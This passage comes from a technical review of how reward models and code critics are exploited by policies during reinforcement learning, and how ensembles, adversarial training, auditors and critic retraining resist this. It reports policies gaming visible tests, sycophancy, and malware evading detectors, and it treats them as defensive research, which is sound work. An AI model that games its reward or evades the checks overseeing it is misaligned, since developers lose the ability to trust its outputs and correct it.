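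The fall in quality was harder to prevent with reinforcement learning. The minimum and the disagreement penalty reduced it, but prevented it only when combined with a small penalty for moving away from the starting policy. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which lowered quality considerably. Ensembles of four and five members performed about equally well.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human preference data and were less optimistic. They compared two kinds of five-member ensemble. Members of the first kind shared a pretrained model and differed only in their fine-tuning seeds, much as in the experiments by Coste and colleagues. Members of the second kind each came from a separate pretraining run, with a different seed and a different sample of text. On a summarisation task, best-of-n selection with a single reward model beat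 the starting policy 85.3% of the time, as judged by a larger reward model. The win rate was 87.3% for ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning and 90% for those whose members differed in pretraining.

The reward models were almost equally accurate on data like their training data, but disagreed more as a policy trained against one of them. An ensemble can correct errors of that sort. It could not correct preferences that all its members shared:

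- Policies trained to be helpful put about half of their answers in list form, although only about 8% of answers in the preference data had that form.
- Policies trained to summarise doubled the length of their summaries and copied much more of the source text.
- Policies trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries and left out numbers.

Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the members of an ensemble disagree about borderline answers but make the same wrong guess about answers far from their training data. Code critics trained on one set of labelled bugs could fail in the same way, for example by all favouring a coding style that happened to go with sound code in that set.

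*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) later proved why averaging reward models helps and why the benefit is limited. When n reward models are drawn at random from one training process and averaged, the effect of their independent errors shrinks at a rate of 1/√n, so halving it takes about four times as many models. The average keeps whatever bias the training process gives them all, and a policy optimised against it learns to satisfy that bias.

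### How independent current judges are

Using models from different companies should make errors less alike than changing a random seed does. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The majority answer of 100 people counted as correct. Kohli converted the average correlation between two judges' errors, φ, into an effective number of independent votes:

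effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

where k is the number of judges. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, the panel was worth about 2.2 votes. However many judges with that correlation a developer added, the total could not exceed 1/φ, or about 2.6.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 questions, whereas fewer than one such case would be expected if their errors were independent. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge was right 71.8% of the time. On two similar datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. Some of the shared errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, since Kohli deliberately included questions on which people disagreed. But the panel was also equivalent to only two independent votes on a separate test of choosing the better of two answers.

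*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves that the average correlation between critics' errors doesn't determine how often all the critics fail together. Suppose three critics each miss 20% of flaws, and any two of them both miss 4%, as they would if their errors were unrelated. All three could still miss anywhere from none of the flaws to 4% of them. No voting rule can catch a flaw that every critic passes, so its miss rate can't be lower than the rate at which all three miss together.

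Chen measured the equivalent rate for 67 models solving problems rather than reviewing solutions. All 67 failed the same 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems (5.2%), about two and a half times as many as the correlations between pairs of models predicted. The rate was 7.9% on a set of programming tasks. A developer therefore has to measure joint misses directly, on a large sample of known flaws. Even if at least one critic caught each of 300 known flaws, the joint miss rate could still be as high as about 1%.

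### What disagreement can't reveal

Disagreement between critics is easy to monitor because it needs no ground truth. (Adv-RM, a method of adversarial training, uses it to find reward-model errors.) It is a poor warning of shared errors, however. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show why with a simple model in which J judges have errors of equal variance σ² and average correlation ρ:

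- variance of the ensemble's average error = σ²(1 + (J − 1)ρ) / J
- expected disagreement = σ²(J − 1)(1 − ρ) / J

As the judges' errors become more correlated, the ensemble's error grows and the judges disagree less. At a correlation of 1, the judges never disagree and averaging removes none of the error. Afrin and Shihab also prove that no calculation using only the judges' scores can identify an error they all share, so identifying one requires an outside check.

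Even independent errors become a problem if the search is large enough. Afrin and Shihab show that, under standard assumptions about the errors, best-of-K selection overrates its winner by at most √(2v log K) on average, apart from any constant offset in the scores, where v bounds the spread of the ensemble's error. Halving v lowers this bound, but squaring the number of candidates, for example from 32 to 1,024, raises it back to the same value. The result does not cover a policy that changes as it trains.

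They also compared the combination rules on 120 grade-school mathematics problems, with five judges choosing among 32 answers from a very small model. The mean selected a correct answer for 10.0% of the problems, and the minimum and the disagreement penalty each selected one for 10.8%, or one more problem. A perfect judge would have reached about 37%. On average, five judges together did 2.8 points better than one. The choice of rule apparently mattered little here, although such a small test could have missed a modest difference.

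### One model voting several times

Taking several votes from one model is a weaker form of ensemble, because the model has the same learned weaknesses each time it votes. Sun and colleagues tried this as a defence for vulnerability detectors. They made five copies of each function, randomly renamed up to two identifiers in each copy, and took the majority of a single detector's verdicts on the copies. They tested the vote against names they had optimised to fool that detector.

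| Detector | Attack success, single verdict | Attack success, vote over five copies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5% | 34.6% |
| CodeAstra | 85.4% | 82.7% |
| StarCoder2 15B | 16.3% | 14.6% |

The vote lowered attack success by only 1.6 to 8.9 percentage points. Repeated votes help when a verdict depends on accidental details that differ from copy to copy. Most copies here probably still contained the text that misled the detector, because many functions have more than two identifiers, and voting can't help much in that case. Zhao and colleagues' majority vote over five attempts by one judge had a similar limit. Neither experiment tested a vote among different models.

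### Transfer between different detectors

The malware experiments in *REPLICANT* are a better test of diversity because the detectors differed in design, features and the period their training data came from. McFadden and colleagues compared their learned policy, which could adapt each sample to the target detector's verdicts, with fixed samples that had already evaded the stand-in detector.

| How the target differed from the stand-in | Success of learned policy | Success of fixed samples |
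|---|---|---|
| Different training examples only | 96.6% | 59.4% |
| Different architecture | 87.4% | 44.7% |
| Different features | 78.8% | 42.5% |
| Different architecture, features and training period | 73.0% | 41.3% |

Differences between detectors protected much better against fixed samples than against a policy that received the target's verdicts. Part of the policy's advantage came from having more attempts. Across all pairings of stand-in and target, the success rate was 43.3% for fixed samples, 59.4% for an agent that chose changes at random with the same twenty queries as the policy, and 78.8% for the learned policy.

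DRMD, the only detector trained by reinforcement learning, was the hardest target. When it also differed from the stand-in in features and training period, the learned policy succeeded on 41.1% of samples, and fixed samples succeeded 4.2% of the time. This suggests that a different training method gives more protection than different data. But DRMD also resisted random changes better than the other detectors, so the low success rates against it may not be due only to its difference from the stand-in.

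A policy in training can likewise adapt to every critic that contributes to its reward, so critics that rarely made the same errors before training may make them more often as training continues. A critic kept out of the reward is closer to a target that receives only fixed samples.

The experiment does not directly test a combined vote, because each attack had to get past only one target at a time. A sample that the policy has adapted to the target may no longer pass the stand-in, so 73.0% is not the rate at which malware would get past both. Fixed samples provide a closer test, because any that transferred had passed both detectors. About 41% transferred even when the detectors differed in all three respects and the attack had not been optimised against the second. An attack optimised against both might succeed more often, while a larger panel might stop more attacks. Voting is also not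 a safeguard by itself. Each random forest takes a vote among many decision trees that share features and training data, and a policy trained on one forest usually got past another.

### Costs, and a critic kept out of training

An ensemble of critics is most useful when its members are about equally good and a test on known flaws shows that they miss different ones. Chen found that a mixture of different models beat repeated samples from one model when their quality was matched. Adding much weaker critics can dilute the best critic's verdict, as in Kohli's panel.

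Running five critics takes about five times as much compute as running one, and pretraining each separately takes far more. A design that needs less compute gives one reward model several output layers. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reports that three such outputs limited overoptimization about as well as three separate reward models. But the outputs share nearly all their parameters, and results from Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that shared pretraining contributes to shared errors.

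A developer with several critics can also leave one out of the reward and use it only to monitor training. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), for example, the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family grade the same answers every 20 training steps. If the training judge is always more generous by the same amount, the gap between their scores stays constant. A widening gap suggests that the policy is learning to exploit the training judge.

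The monitoring critic should have different training data as well as different parameters. Eisenstein and colleagues found more reward hacking when they evaluated their policies with a model that had never seen the preference data than with the larger reward model trained on that data. Even then, most judges may share some errors. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, the weak training judge wrongly gave credit about seven times as often as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same. Both judges came from OpenAI, so judges from different companies may have less similar errors.

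If both critics share an error, their scores rise together and no gap appears. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether agents take improper shortcuts, judges from Anthropic and OpenAI agreed on 93.6% of runs. People also labelled a small set of deliberately difficult cases, and the judges matched the human label on only 18 of the 23 where they agreed with each other. Human reviewers therefore need to check some programs that every critic has passed, as well as those on which the critics disagree.

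## Adversarial training of critics

Adversarial training tries to remove a critic's errors, whereas an ensemble relies on other critics to make up for them. Developers search for flawed outputs that the critic passes, then train the critic on them with correct labels. The contractors who produced CriticGPT's training data did something similar by hand when they inserted bugs and checked that the critic had missed each one at least once.

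### The worst case and the search for it

Ordinary training minimises a critic's average error on a fixed collection of examples. Adversarial training minimises its average error on the worst version of each example:

min over φ of E [ max over x′ ∈ Δ(x) of L(c_φ(x′), y) ]

Here x is a program, y is its correct label, and c_φ is the critic with parameters φ. L is the loss, which is large when the critic's verdict is badly wrong, and E is the average over the training examples. Δ(x) is the set of altered versions of x that an attacker could produce. The inner step searches Δ(x) for the version with the highest loss, and the outer step adjusts φ to reduce the loss on that version. The label y stays correct because the changes preserve what the program does.

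A program has too many possible versions for anyone to compute the inner maximum, so developers train the critic on the worst version their search finds. A later search that finds nothing may be too weak. Developers also have to choose Δ(x), and the training may not protect against changes they leave out.

Wrong labels can reverse the effect of adversarial training. Košťál and Jureček (2026), in *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, added altered malware to the training data of a classifier that 26.1% of altered test samples had evaded. Correctly labelled additions lowered that rate in nearly every configuration, but it rose to 92.8% when altered samples labelled as harmless made up 0.5% of the training data. The classifier's F1 score on ordinary files stayed at 99.6 out of 100, so a standard test would not have revealed the problem. The additions still helped when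 a tenth of them were mislabelled, but did harm when a fifth were.

A policy writes new programs instead of only altering labeled ones, so developers can't reuse the old labels and need another way to tell which programs are flawed. Using a second critic to label them is risky because a search for one critic's errors also finds errors that both critics share. If the second detector had supplied the labels in the *REPLICANT* transfer tests, about two in five would have been wrong, even when the detectors had little in common.

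### Hardening malware detectors

*How to Train your Antivirus* applies adversarial training to a classifier used in a commercial antivirus product. The classifier judges programs from reports of what they did when run. A reinforcement-learning agent edited these reports to get them past the classifier, using only edits that an attacker could reproduce in a working program. The researchers then retrained the classifier on the original and edited reports, and repeated the process for 15 rounds. The attack success rate fell from 73.8% to 0% when the agent could make up to 1,000 edits per report, and from 80.2% to 1.6% when it could make up to 2,000. Accuracy on unedited reports stayed at about 99%.

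The researchers also tried the standard method from image recognition, which uses the classifier's gradients to choose the edits, but attack success stayed above 70%. That method can produce reports that no real program would generate, so the classifier learns to resist attacks that cannot happen. The experiment was limited to three malware families, and the agent edited reports rather than programs. The researchers estimated that altering and rerunning the programs would have taken seven years of computing, compared with 45 hours for the reports.

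Stopping adversarial training after one round can leave most of the weakness in place. *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models* (Jurečková, Jureček and colleagues, 2026) compared a single round of attack and retraining with rounds repeated until the attacker found almost nothing new.

| Malware family | Evasion before hardening | After one round | After repeated rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
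| Mokes | 95.8% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Strab | 77.4% | 45.3% | 1.9% |
| DCRat | 96.0% | 90.0% | 0% |

For DCRat, the attacker found 155 new evasive samples in each of three consecutive rounds before its success collapsed. One round taught the detector to recognise the first batch, but the attacker could easily find others. The percentages apparently rest on about 50 test samples per family, so the 1.9% for Strab represents a single sample. That sample took 3,118 queries, whereas successful evasions took 31 on average before hardening. Needing that many queries might deter a human attacker, but would matter less to a policy in training. All the detectors were random forests, and the researchers used the same attack method and set of possible changes for training and testing.

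McFadden and colleagues also tested hardened detectors against a second kind of attacker. They made two hardened versions of each of their seven Android detectors, training each version for 15 rounds on examples from a different search method. For the first version, they trained a new *REPLICANT* policy against the detector in every round and kept all the evasive samples it produced while learning. They doubled the policy's training every five rounds, because otherwise it soon stopped finding new samples. For the second version, a greedy search chose changes for each app separately, based on how much they contributed to the detector's score. This search is deterministic, so it kept returning to a small set of changes and produced less varied examples. The researchers then attacked both versions of each detector with both methods, and gave both methods access to the detector's confidence scores.

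| Detector | Learned attacker, after varied examples | Learned attacker, after narrow examples | Greedy attacker, after varied examples | Greedy attacker, after narrow examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | 9.8% | 99.9% | 10.1% | 100.0% |
| SecSVM | 8.9% | 48.4% | 9.3% | 49.3% |
| Random forest | 1.9% | 77.4% | 3.7% | 7.8% |
| DeepDrebin | 7.2% | 12.1% | 17.2% | 13.6% |
| RAMDA | 16.0% | 86.9% | 14.0% | 19.6% |
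| HCC | 18.2% | 25.7% | 51.2% | 46.6% |
| DRMD | 7.6% | 86.4% | 8.8% | 12.2% |
| Mean | 9.9% | 62.4% | 16.3% | 35.6% |

With varied examples, attack success fell to 9.9% for the learned attacker and 16.3% for the greedy one, whose samples were not used in that training. With narrow examples, the figures were 62.4% and 35.6%. The random forest and DRMD results show most clearly that testing a critic only against its training attack can overstate its robustness. After training on narrow examples, both resisted the greedy attacker used in that training about nine times in ten, but the learned attacker got past them 77% and 86% of the time.

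McFadden and colleagues credit the variety of the examples, though the two methods may also have produced different numbers of examples. Variety didn't always help. HCC still let through about half of the greedy attacker's samples, and DeepDrebin did nearly as well with narrow examples as with varied ones.

The hardened detectors were less accurate on ordinary apps at first. In the first month after training, the mean F1 score was 80.4 without hardening, 77.3 after hardening with narrow examples and 74.8 with varied ones. A few detectors accounted for most of the loss. SecSVM dropped from 78.7 to 60.8, while DeepDrebin's score rose slightly. All the detectors became much less accurate over three years as apps changed, but the mean score over that period was slightly higher with varied examples than without hardening (29.5 against 26.7).

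F1 combines missed malware and false alarms, so these scores don't show which of the two increased. A critic could become hard to evade by flagging more of everything, and a policy rewarded by such a critic would have little reason to fix flaws. Developers should therefore measure a hardened critic's false-alarm rate along with its miss rate.

### When the attacker has other changes to choose from

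McFadden and colleagues then hardened detectors using only half of the available changes. When the attacker was limited to that half, its learned policy succeeded 8.7% of the time against detectors trained on varied examples and 49.5% of the time against those trained on narrow examples. When the attacker could use all the changes, these rates rose to 91.3% and 96.1%. The advantage of training on varied examples therefore fell from 41 points to 5.

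This is the most discouraging result for code critics. The malware agents chose from a fixed set of a few thousand changes, so a defender who knew the set could train on all of it. A language model isn't limited to a fixed set, so a critic will always have trained on only some of what the policy could write.

However, training reinforces only what a policy already samples, so hardening a critic against the flaws that the policy often writes should protect the critic better than we would expect from the 91.3%, at least early on. The protection may be brief if other common flaws also get past the critic, as happened in Lyu and colleagues' runs with a banned pattern.

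### A vulnerability detector after adversarial fine-tuning

Sun and colleagues tried adversarial training on one of their language-model detectors, Llama 3.1 8B. They fine-tuned it on examples of all five kinds of change and then optimised new attacks against the fine-tuned version. The share of detected flaws that it still detected under every tested change rose from 0.13% to 3.88%. But the share of vulnerable functions it caught in unaltered code fell from 31.0% to 24.7%.

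Of the 5,000 vulnerable functions, the detector caught about 1,550 before the fine-tuning and about 1,240 afterwards. The number it caught in every altered version rose from 2 to about 48. After the fine-tuning, the detector therefore caught about 46 more functions against an attacker who could choose the best of five changes, but more than 300 fewer when the programmer wasn't trying to hide anything. A policy early in training is more like that programmer than the attacker.

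The effect also varied greatly between kinds of change. Two of the five almost stopped working and two others became less effective, but the success rate of the fifth rose from 43% to 90%, even though the training examples included it. When Sun and colleagues repeated this kind of attack on the original detector with different seeds, its success rate varied by only about 11 points, so chance probably doesn't explain the rise. A developer who tested only the other four kinds would have concluded that the detector had improved.

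The experiment tested one fairly weak detector, apparently with a single round of fine-tuning. The malware results suggest that further rounds, with the newly found attacks added to the training data, might have made the fifth kind less successful too, but would not necessarily have restored the lost detections.

### Finding the errors of reward models

A vulnerability detector's altered examples keep their known labels, but an answer to an open-ended question has no such label. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, used a second reward model to find and label examples. In their method, Adv-RM, an adversarial policy learns to write answers that the target reward model scores highly and the second model scores poorly. If the two scores are R₁ and R₂, the policy earns

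- R₁ − λR₂ if R₁ is above the target model's average score for ordinary answers to that prompt
- R₁ − C otherwise

The constant C is large enough that the second case is always worse than the first. The weight λ is greater than 1, so the policy gains more from a very low second score than from a very high first one. Without that weight, it could succeed by finding good answers that one model scored higher than the other did.

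Bukharin and colleagues kept only answers on which the models disagreed far more than usual. They paired each one with an ordinary answer that had an above-average score and labelled the ordinary answer as better. No person checked the labels. They added about 1,000 pairs to the training data, retrained the reward model from scratch and repeated the process. After two rounds, the search no longer worked.

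In a separate test on three leading reward models, people agreed that the answer found by the search was the worse one in 79% to 100% of cases. The labels are therefore mostly right, but for the reward model with the lowest agreement, the share of wrong or doubtful labels is close to the level at which Košťál and Jureček's additions began to do harm. The two experiments are very different, so this comparison is only a reason to check the labels. Disagreement was a useful signal only in extreme cases. Its correlation with quality was −0.70 on the adversarial policy's answers but almost zero (−0.05) on ordinary answers, so it is better suited to finding bad examples than to penalising a policy's everyday outputs.

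When the researchers trained new policies against the hardened reward model, the policies kept improving on their starting point for two to three times as many steps as with an ordinary reward model, but their best performance was only slightly higher. The hardened model therefore mainly gives developers more room for error in deciding when to stop training.

Adding more than about 1,000 pairs made the final policy worse, and Bukharin and colleagues suspect that the examples were too alike. The procedure took about three times as much computing as standard training. The search misses any answer that both reward models overrate. Many of the answers it found were conspicuously bad, such as long texts with nonsense in the middle, whereas a policy trained normally for too long tended to produce decent answers with minor quirks. The search may therefore teach a critic about errors that few policies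 would exploit.

### A separate auditor

In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) left the reward model unchanged and trained a second model to recognise when a policy was exploiting it. A policy called the Hacker learns to get high scores from the reward model. The Auditor, a small classifier, reads the reward model's internal activations and estimates the probability that an answer is genuinely good. The Hacker also loses reward when this probability is low, so it has to find exploits that the Auditor misses, and the Auditor trains on those exploits.

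The Auditor's good examples are the preferred answers from the reward model's training data, checked against a measure of real quality. Bad examples are harder to choose, because some of the Hacker's high-scoring answers are good. Beigi and colleagues used a Hacker's answer as a bad example if it scored higher than the preferred answer to the same prompt and its activations did not differ from the rejected answer's in the way the preferred answer's did.

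In later training on programming tasks, policies cheated on 18.4% of tasks when the Auditor had learned from automatically selected examples, compared with 27.9% when it had learned from all the Hacker's answers. Selecting examples by measuring their real quality gave 19.8%, so the automatic method worked about as well as having the correct labels.

After this contest, the researchers froze the Auditor and trained a new policy on a combined reward:

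reward = R × A^γ

R is the reward model's score, and γ sets how strongly a low A reduces it. With γ at 3, the value that worked best for code, an answer keeps 73% of its score if A is 0.9 but less than 1% if A is 0.2. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B. Cheating means writing code that games the visible tests, as judged by GPT-4. The last column is the share of tasks for which the model's first attempt passed the hidden tests.

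| Reward used to train the policy | Cheating | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 3.8% | 31.6% |
| Original reward model | 56.9% | 37.1% |
| Ensemble of reward models | 40.6% | 36.5% |
| Adv-RM | 36.4% | 37.3% |
| Reward model retrained on the Hacker's answers | 32.3% | 36.8% |
| Original reward model with the Auditor | 18.4% | 38.4% |

The Auditor cut cheating by two-thirds without reducing the number of tasks solved. On a test of sycophancy, where a model gives up a correct answer because the user disagrees, it reduced the rate from 67.6% to 36.4%, close to the starting policy's 34.1%.

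Retraining the reward model on the Hacker's answers helped less than using the Auditor. This may be because the Auditor uses more information, since genuine and exploitative answers could have almost the same score while differing in the activations that produced it. Beigi and colleagues instead attribute the difference to the Auditor checking every answer throughout training, whereas they consider a retrained reward model a one-time repair. That explanation is less likely, because a reward model also scores every answer and the Auditor was frozen too.

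On test sets of genuine and exploitative code, the Auditor misclassified only 5% to 6% of each. The later policy still cheated on 18.4% of tasks, almost five times as often as before training. Either the exploits that the Auditor missed became more common, or cheating on some tasks still earned more reward than not cheating, even after the reward was reduced. The low error rate on a fixed test set did not reveal this cheating, the same problem that Lyu and colleagues found with accurate judges.

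The Auditor's protection also depended on which tasks the Hacker had been trained on. An Auditor trained on sycophancy lowered cheating on code only from 61.3% to 48.2%, while one trained on code lowered it to 19.6%. Cheating on tests is also easier to notice than a subtle security flaw. Nobody has reported whether a code critic's activations distinguish sound programs from programs with flaws that the critic misses. The method would not help if the critic's training data had labelled programs with such flaws as sound, because the critic may then not represent the difference at all.

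### What a guarantee has to assume

All these results come from particular attacks, and a stronger attack might succeed more often. *How to Train your Antivirus* gives a theorem about robustness to every attack built from a fixed set of changes. The attacker's reward is 1 for evading the detector and 0 for failing. The theorem states that the detector resists with probability p if and only if the best possible attack policy has an average reward of 1 − p.

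This is nearly true by definition, because the average reward is the attack success rate. But it is hard to know whether an attack policy is the best possible. If an agent succeeds 1.6% of the time, p is at most 98.4%, but a better agent could show that p is lower. The result also applies only to the chosen changes, and McFadden and colleagues' experiment with withheld changes showed how much can depend on that choice.

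*Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz, 2025) describes a different approach, which builds robustness into the detector. It relies on the fact that malware authors can easily add material to a finished program but find it hard to remove any. Suppose every feature the detector uses can only stay the same or increase when an attacker changes the program. Suppose also that the detector is monotonic, meaning its suspicion score never falls when a feature increases. Then no sequence of changes can lower the score, so the detector will still catch any malware it caught before the changes. The proof requires no search for attacks, but it depends on a correct list of the changes attackers can make. If the list omits a change that lowers a feature, the guarantee no longer holds.

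Detectors with this guarantee were worse at separating malware from ordinary software. Gimenez and colleagues chose 40 features by hand that are hard to reduce, and measured each detector's area under the ROC curve. This is the probability that the detector gives a random malicious program a higher score than a random harmless one, so guessing would get 50%. The two monotonic detectors withstood every attack but reached only 69.0% and 76.2%, while detectors of the same two types without the monotonic constraint reached 89.9% and 92.3% on the same features.

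The researchers also built a detector called ERDALT, which learns suitable features from examples of attacks. For instance, an attacker who can swap one function call for an equivalent one can lower the count of either call but not their total, so ERDALT can learn to use the total. Its guarantee holds if the possible changes have a finite number of effects on the features and the training data include all of those effects. In the test, 96.0% of its detections withstood the attacks, so the training data had evidently not included every effect. Its score for separating malware from ordinary software was 93.0%.

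Ordinary adversarial training did about as well. Around 95% of detections withstood the attacks, and there was almost no loss of accuracy. However, these attacks were fairly weak. Each had 60 seconds per sample, and most unprotected detectors already withstood more than 70% of them.

Monotonic detection would be hard to use for a code critic. A policy writes the whole program, so it would control most features and can leave out anything suspicious from the start. Under the constraint, the policy would also get no reward for repairs that only add code, because added code could never lower the critic's suspicion score. Adding material to malware doesn't make it harmless, but adding a check on the length of an input can repair a real flaw in a program.

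Removing features that a policy can change freely is more practical. Sun and colleagues used a fixed cleaning step to simplify each function before the detector read it, which made three of their five kinds of change ineffective without any retraining. The other two worked as well as before. On unaltered code, the cleaning raised the number of vulnerable functions that Llama 3.1 8B caught from 1,552 to 1,685, which suggests that some of the removed material had been influencing its verdicts.

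## Retraining the critic while the policy learns

Hardening a critic before the policy's training starts protects it against the flaws that its developers found in advance. As the policy trains, its outputs change, and a frozen critic has to judge programs that are less and less like the ones it learned from. Its overall miss rate can then rise, because more of the remaining flaws are of the kinds it tends to miss. The policy may also begin to write kinds of flaw that were absent from the critic's training data. Retraining the critic can lower its miss rates for the kinds that have become common.

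*Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models* (Han, Hu and Liu, 2026) gives an extreme example of what happens without retraining. Its critic is of the older type that estimates future reward, so it reads an unfinished answer and predicts whether the finished one will pass an exact check. Training adjusts the policy to raise this prediction. The task was to make 24 from four given numbers. When the researchers kept updating the critic on the policy's recent answers, the policy's accuracy rose from 44.0% to 57.5%. When they froze the critic, the policy's accuracy reached 49.3% and then collapsed to 0.5%, while the critic's predicted chance of success approached 100%. The critic was equally accurate at the start of both runs. This policy could follow the critic's gradient, so it probably found the critic's errors much faster than a policy that receives only scores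 would.

### Where the labels come from

Developers can update a critic in several ways. In periodic retraining, they label some of the policy's recent outputs between training runs and retrain the critic on them. In joint training, the critic and the policy both learn from the same outputs at every step. Developers can also train the critic as the policy's opponent, so that it earns reward when its objections succeed.

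All of these methods need a way to tell whether the critic was right. People or a stronger model can label a sample of outputs between runs, and unit tests can label every program during joint training. When an opponent raises objections, either a validator must check them or a judge must decide whether to believe them.

The critic's own verdicts can't serve as labels for retraining it. Every flawed program it passed would be labeled sound, and the retrained critic would learn to pass such programs more confidently. Asking people to review only the programs that the critic flags wouldn't fix this, because they would correct its false alarms but never see the flawed programs it passed.

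### Malware detectors updated every month

Malware changes even when nobody is attacking a particular detector, so developers have to update their detectors anyway. McFadden and colleagues tested whether these routine updates also protect against evasion. Over three years of test data, they updated both ordinary and adversarially trained Android detectors every month with 400 labelled new apps, choosing the apps that each detector was least certain about. In another version, they also altered each month's new malware to try to evade the detector, and added the apps that succeeded to the update.

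| Detector | F1 on ordinary apps | Attack success, full access | Attack success, verdicts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never updated | 26.7 | 99.9% | 93.9% |
| Updated with new apps | 49.8 | 98.2% | 88.5% |
| Hardened, never updated | 29.5 | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Hardened, updated with new apps | 47.9 | 19.4% | 20.6% |
| Updated with new apps and altered malware | 49.0 | 0.6% | 0.8% |

Updating the ordinary detectors nearly doubled their F1 score, but an attacker with full access still succeeded 98.2% of the time. After the same updates, attack success against the hardened detectors rose from 0.1% to 19.4%. A developer tracking only F1 would have seen a large improvement and missed the weakened protection. Adding altered malware to each update kept attack success at 0.6%, with an F1 score less than a point below the best.

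These attackers stopped learning before the updates began, whereas a policy in training would keep learning as the detectors changed. That difference could matter a great deal. In the researchers' test of hardening within one period, an attacker trained afresh against the hardened detectors succeeded 9.9% of the time, compared with 0.1% for the fixed attacker here, although the two tests also covered different lengths of time. The 0.6% therefore shows that updates can preserve protection against a known attacker, but it is weak evidence that they would keep up with one that is still learning.

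The way McFadden and colleagues chose new apps would also cause problems for a code critic. If developers label only the programs that the critic is least certain about, they will never label the flaws that it passes confidently, and training favours those flaws. A random sample of passed programs would include some of these flaws, but developers would need to label many more programs to find each one.

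### Repeated rounds of feedback

Developers of chat models often alternate between collecting new preferences and training the policy, which keeps the reward model closer to what the policy currently writes. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) studied four such rounds. As in the experiments by Gao and colleagues, a large reward model stood in for human judgement. In each round, the latest policy wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and the large model chose the better answer in each pair. The researchers trained a new, much smaller reward model on these choices, then trained a policy against it. They ran most configurations with eight random seeds.

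The gap between the small model's scores and true quality shrank with each round, and the policies improved, though the gains levelled off after three rounds. In the first round, true quality collapsed once the policy reached a KL divergence of about 200 from its starting point. By the fourth round this collapse no longer occurred, but nothing the researchers tried removed overoptimization entirely.

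Training the reward model on the choices from all rounds worked best, partly because it had more data. But reward models trained only on the latest round's choices also did much better than the first-round model, which had just as many examples, so using recent data helped too. The researchers also tried keeping the old reward models and combining their scores. This helped little with the smallest reward models, but with models about twice as large it worked nearly as well as training on all the data.

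Wolf and colleagues found that the most reliable method was to restart the policy from its original version in every round. When they continued with the previous round's policy, it overoptimised again in the second round and had not recovered by the fourth, even with a better reward model. They attribute this partly to the policy's outputs having become less varied, which would leave the new reward model with few good alternatives to reinforce. A developer who finds that a policy has been exploiting a code critic should therefore probably return to an earlier version of the policy as well as retrain the critic.

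The experiment used small models, with 410 million parameters for the policy. The same large model provided the labels and measured true quality, so by that measure the labels contained no errors. People who label programs will overlook some flaws, and the critic may well miss the same ones.

### A critic that learns from test results

Unit tests can label every program automatically, so developers can update the critic at each training step. In *ExecuCritic*, the policy writes eight programs for each task, and the system runs the tests on all of them. The critic writes a short diagnosis of each program and estimates the probability that it passed. It then learns from the test results to predict passes and failures, score passing programs clearly above failing ones, and name the type of failure, such as a timeout or the wrong use of a library.

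The tests already supply a reward, but a bare pass or fail gives no credit to a program that is almost right. The critic's score can supply that detail, though it can also contain errors for the policy to exploit. *ExecuCritic* therefore lets the critic influence the policy only as far as the critic agrees with the tests:

advantage = A + α × ρ × S

A is the ordinary GRPO advantage for the test results, S is the same advantage for the critic's scores, and α is a constant set to 0.5. ρ is the rank correlation between the critic's scores and the test results within the group. It is high when the critic scores passing programs above failing ones, and near zero when its scores are unrelated to the results.

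A program that the critic scores one standard deviation above average gains 0.35 if ρ is 0.7, but 0.05 if ρ is 0.1. If the critic scores failing programs higher than passing ones, ρ is negative and a high score counts against a program. Each failing program that the critic scores highly reduces the critic's influence on that group, so a policy gains little from writing such programs.

The table gives results for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The first column is the average share of problems solved on six programming benchmarks, and the second is the share of repository issues resolved.

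| Training | Programming problems | Repository issues |
|---|---|---|
| Tests only | 44.9% | 14.6% |
| Tests only, with the critic's help at run time | 45.2% | 15.0% |
| Tests and critic, with ρ fixed at 1 | 46.0% | 15.8% |
| Tests and critic, with the critic trained first | 46.2% | 15.9% |
| Full *ExecuCritic* | 48.3% | 18.3% |

The finished system also uses its critic at run time to rank candidate programs and advise on retries, but the second row shows that this help alone accounts for little of the gain. Fixing ρ at 1, so that the critic always had full influence, removed most of the benefit, and so did training the critic before the policy instead of alongside it. During joint training, the correlation between the critic's scores and the test results rose from 0.18 to 0.71. A critic given instructions but no training reached only 0.31 and tended to pass wrong programs that looked plausible.

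The developers saw no reward hacking, but their design protects the policy only from the critic's errors, not from gaps in the tests. If a program contains a security flaw that no test exercises, it counts as a pass, so the critic learns to pass others like it. If the critic gave such a program a low score anyway, that would conflict with the test results, and the critic's scores would count for less. *ExecuCritic* can help a policy learn more from good tests, but it can't be relied on to catch flaws that the tests miss.

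The formula also gives the critic no clear role when all eight programs fail, which is when a policy most needs guidance. The test results then provide no ranking to compare with the critic's scores, so there is no evidence that those scores deserve any weight.

### An opponent with checkable objections

*RLAC* (2025) also uses outside checks, but its critic proposes one specific way a program is likely to fail, such as an input it handles wrongly, instead of scoring the program. An external validator then checks the objection. If the program fails, the critic earns 1 and the policy earns 0. If the objection is invalid or the program passes, the rewards are reversed.

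The reasoning is that a correct program meets every requirement, including those that nobody has listed. If a critic always picked an unmet requirement whenever one existed, a single check would be enough. In symbols, training looks for

max over policies, min over critics, of E[R(x, c)]

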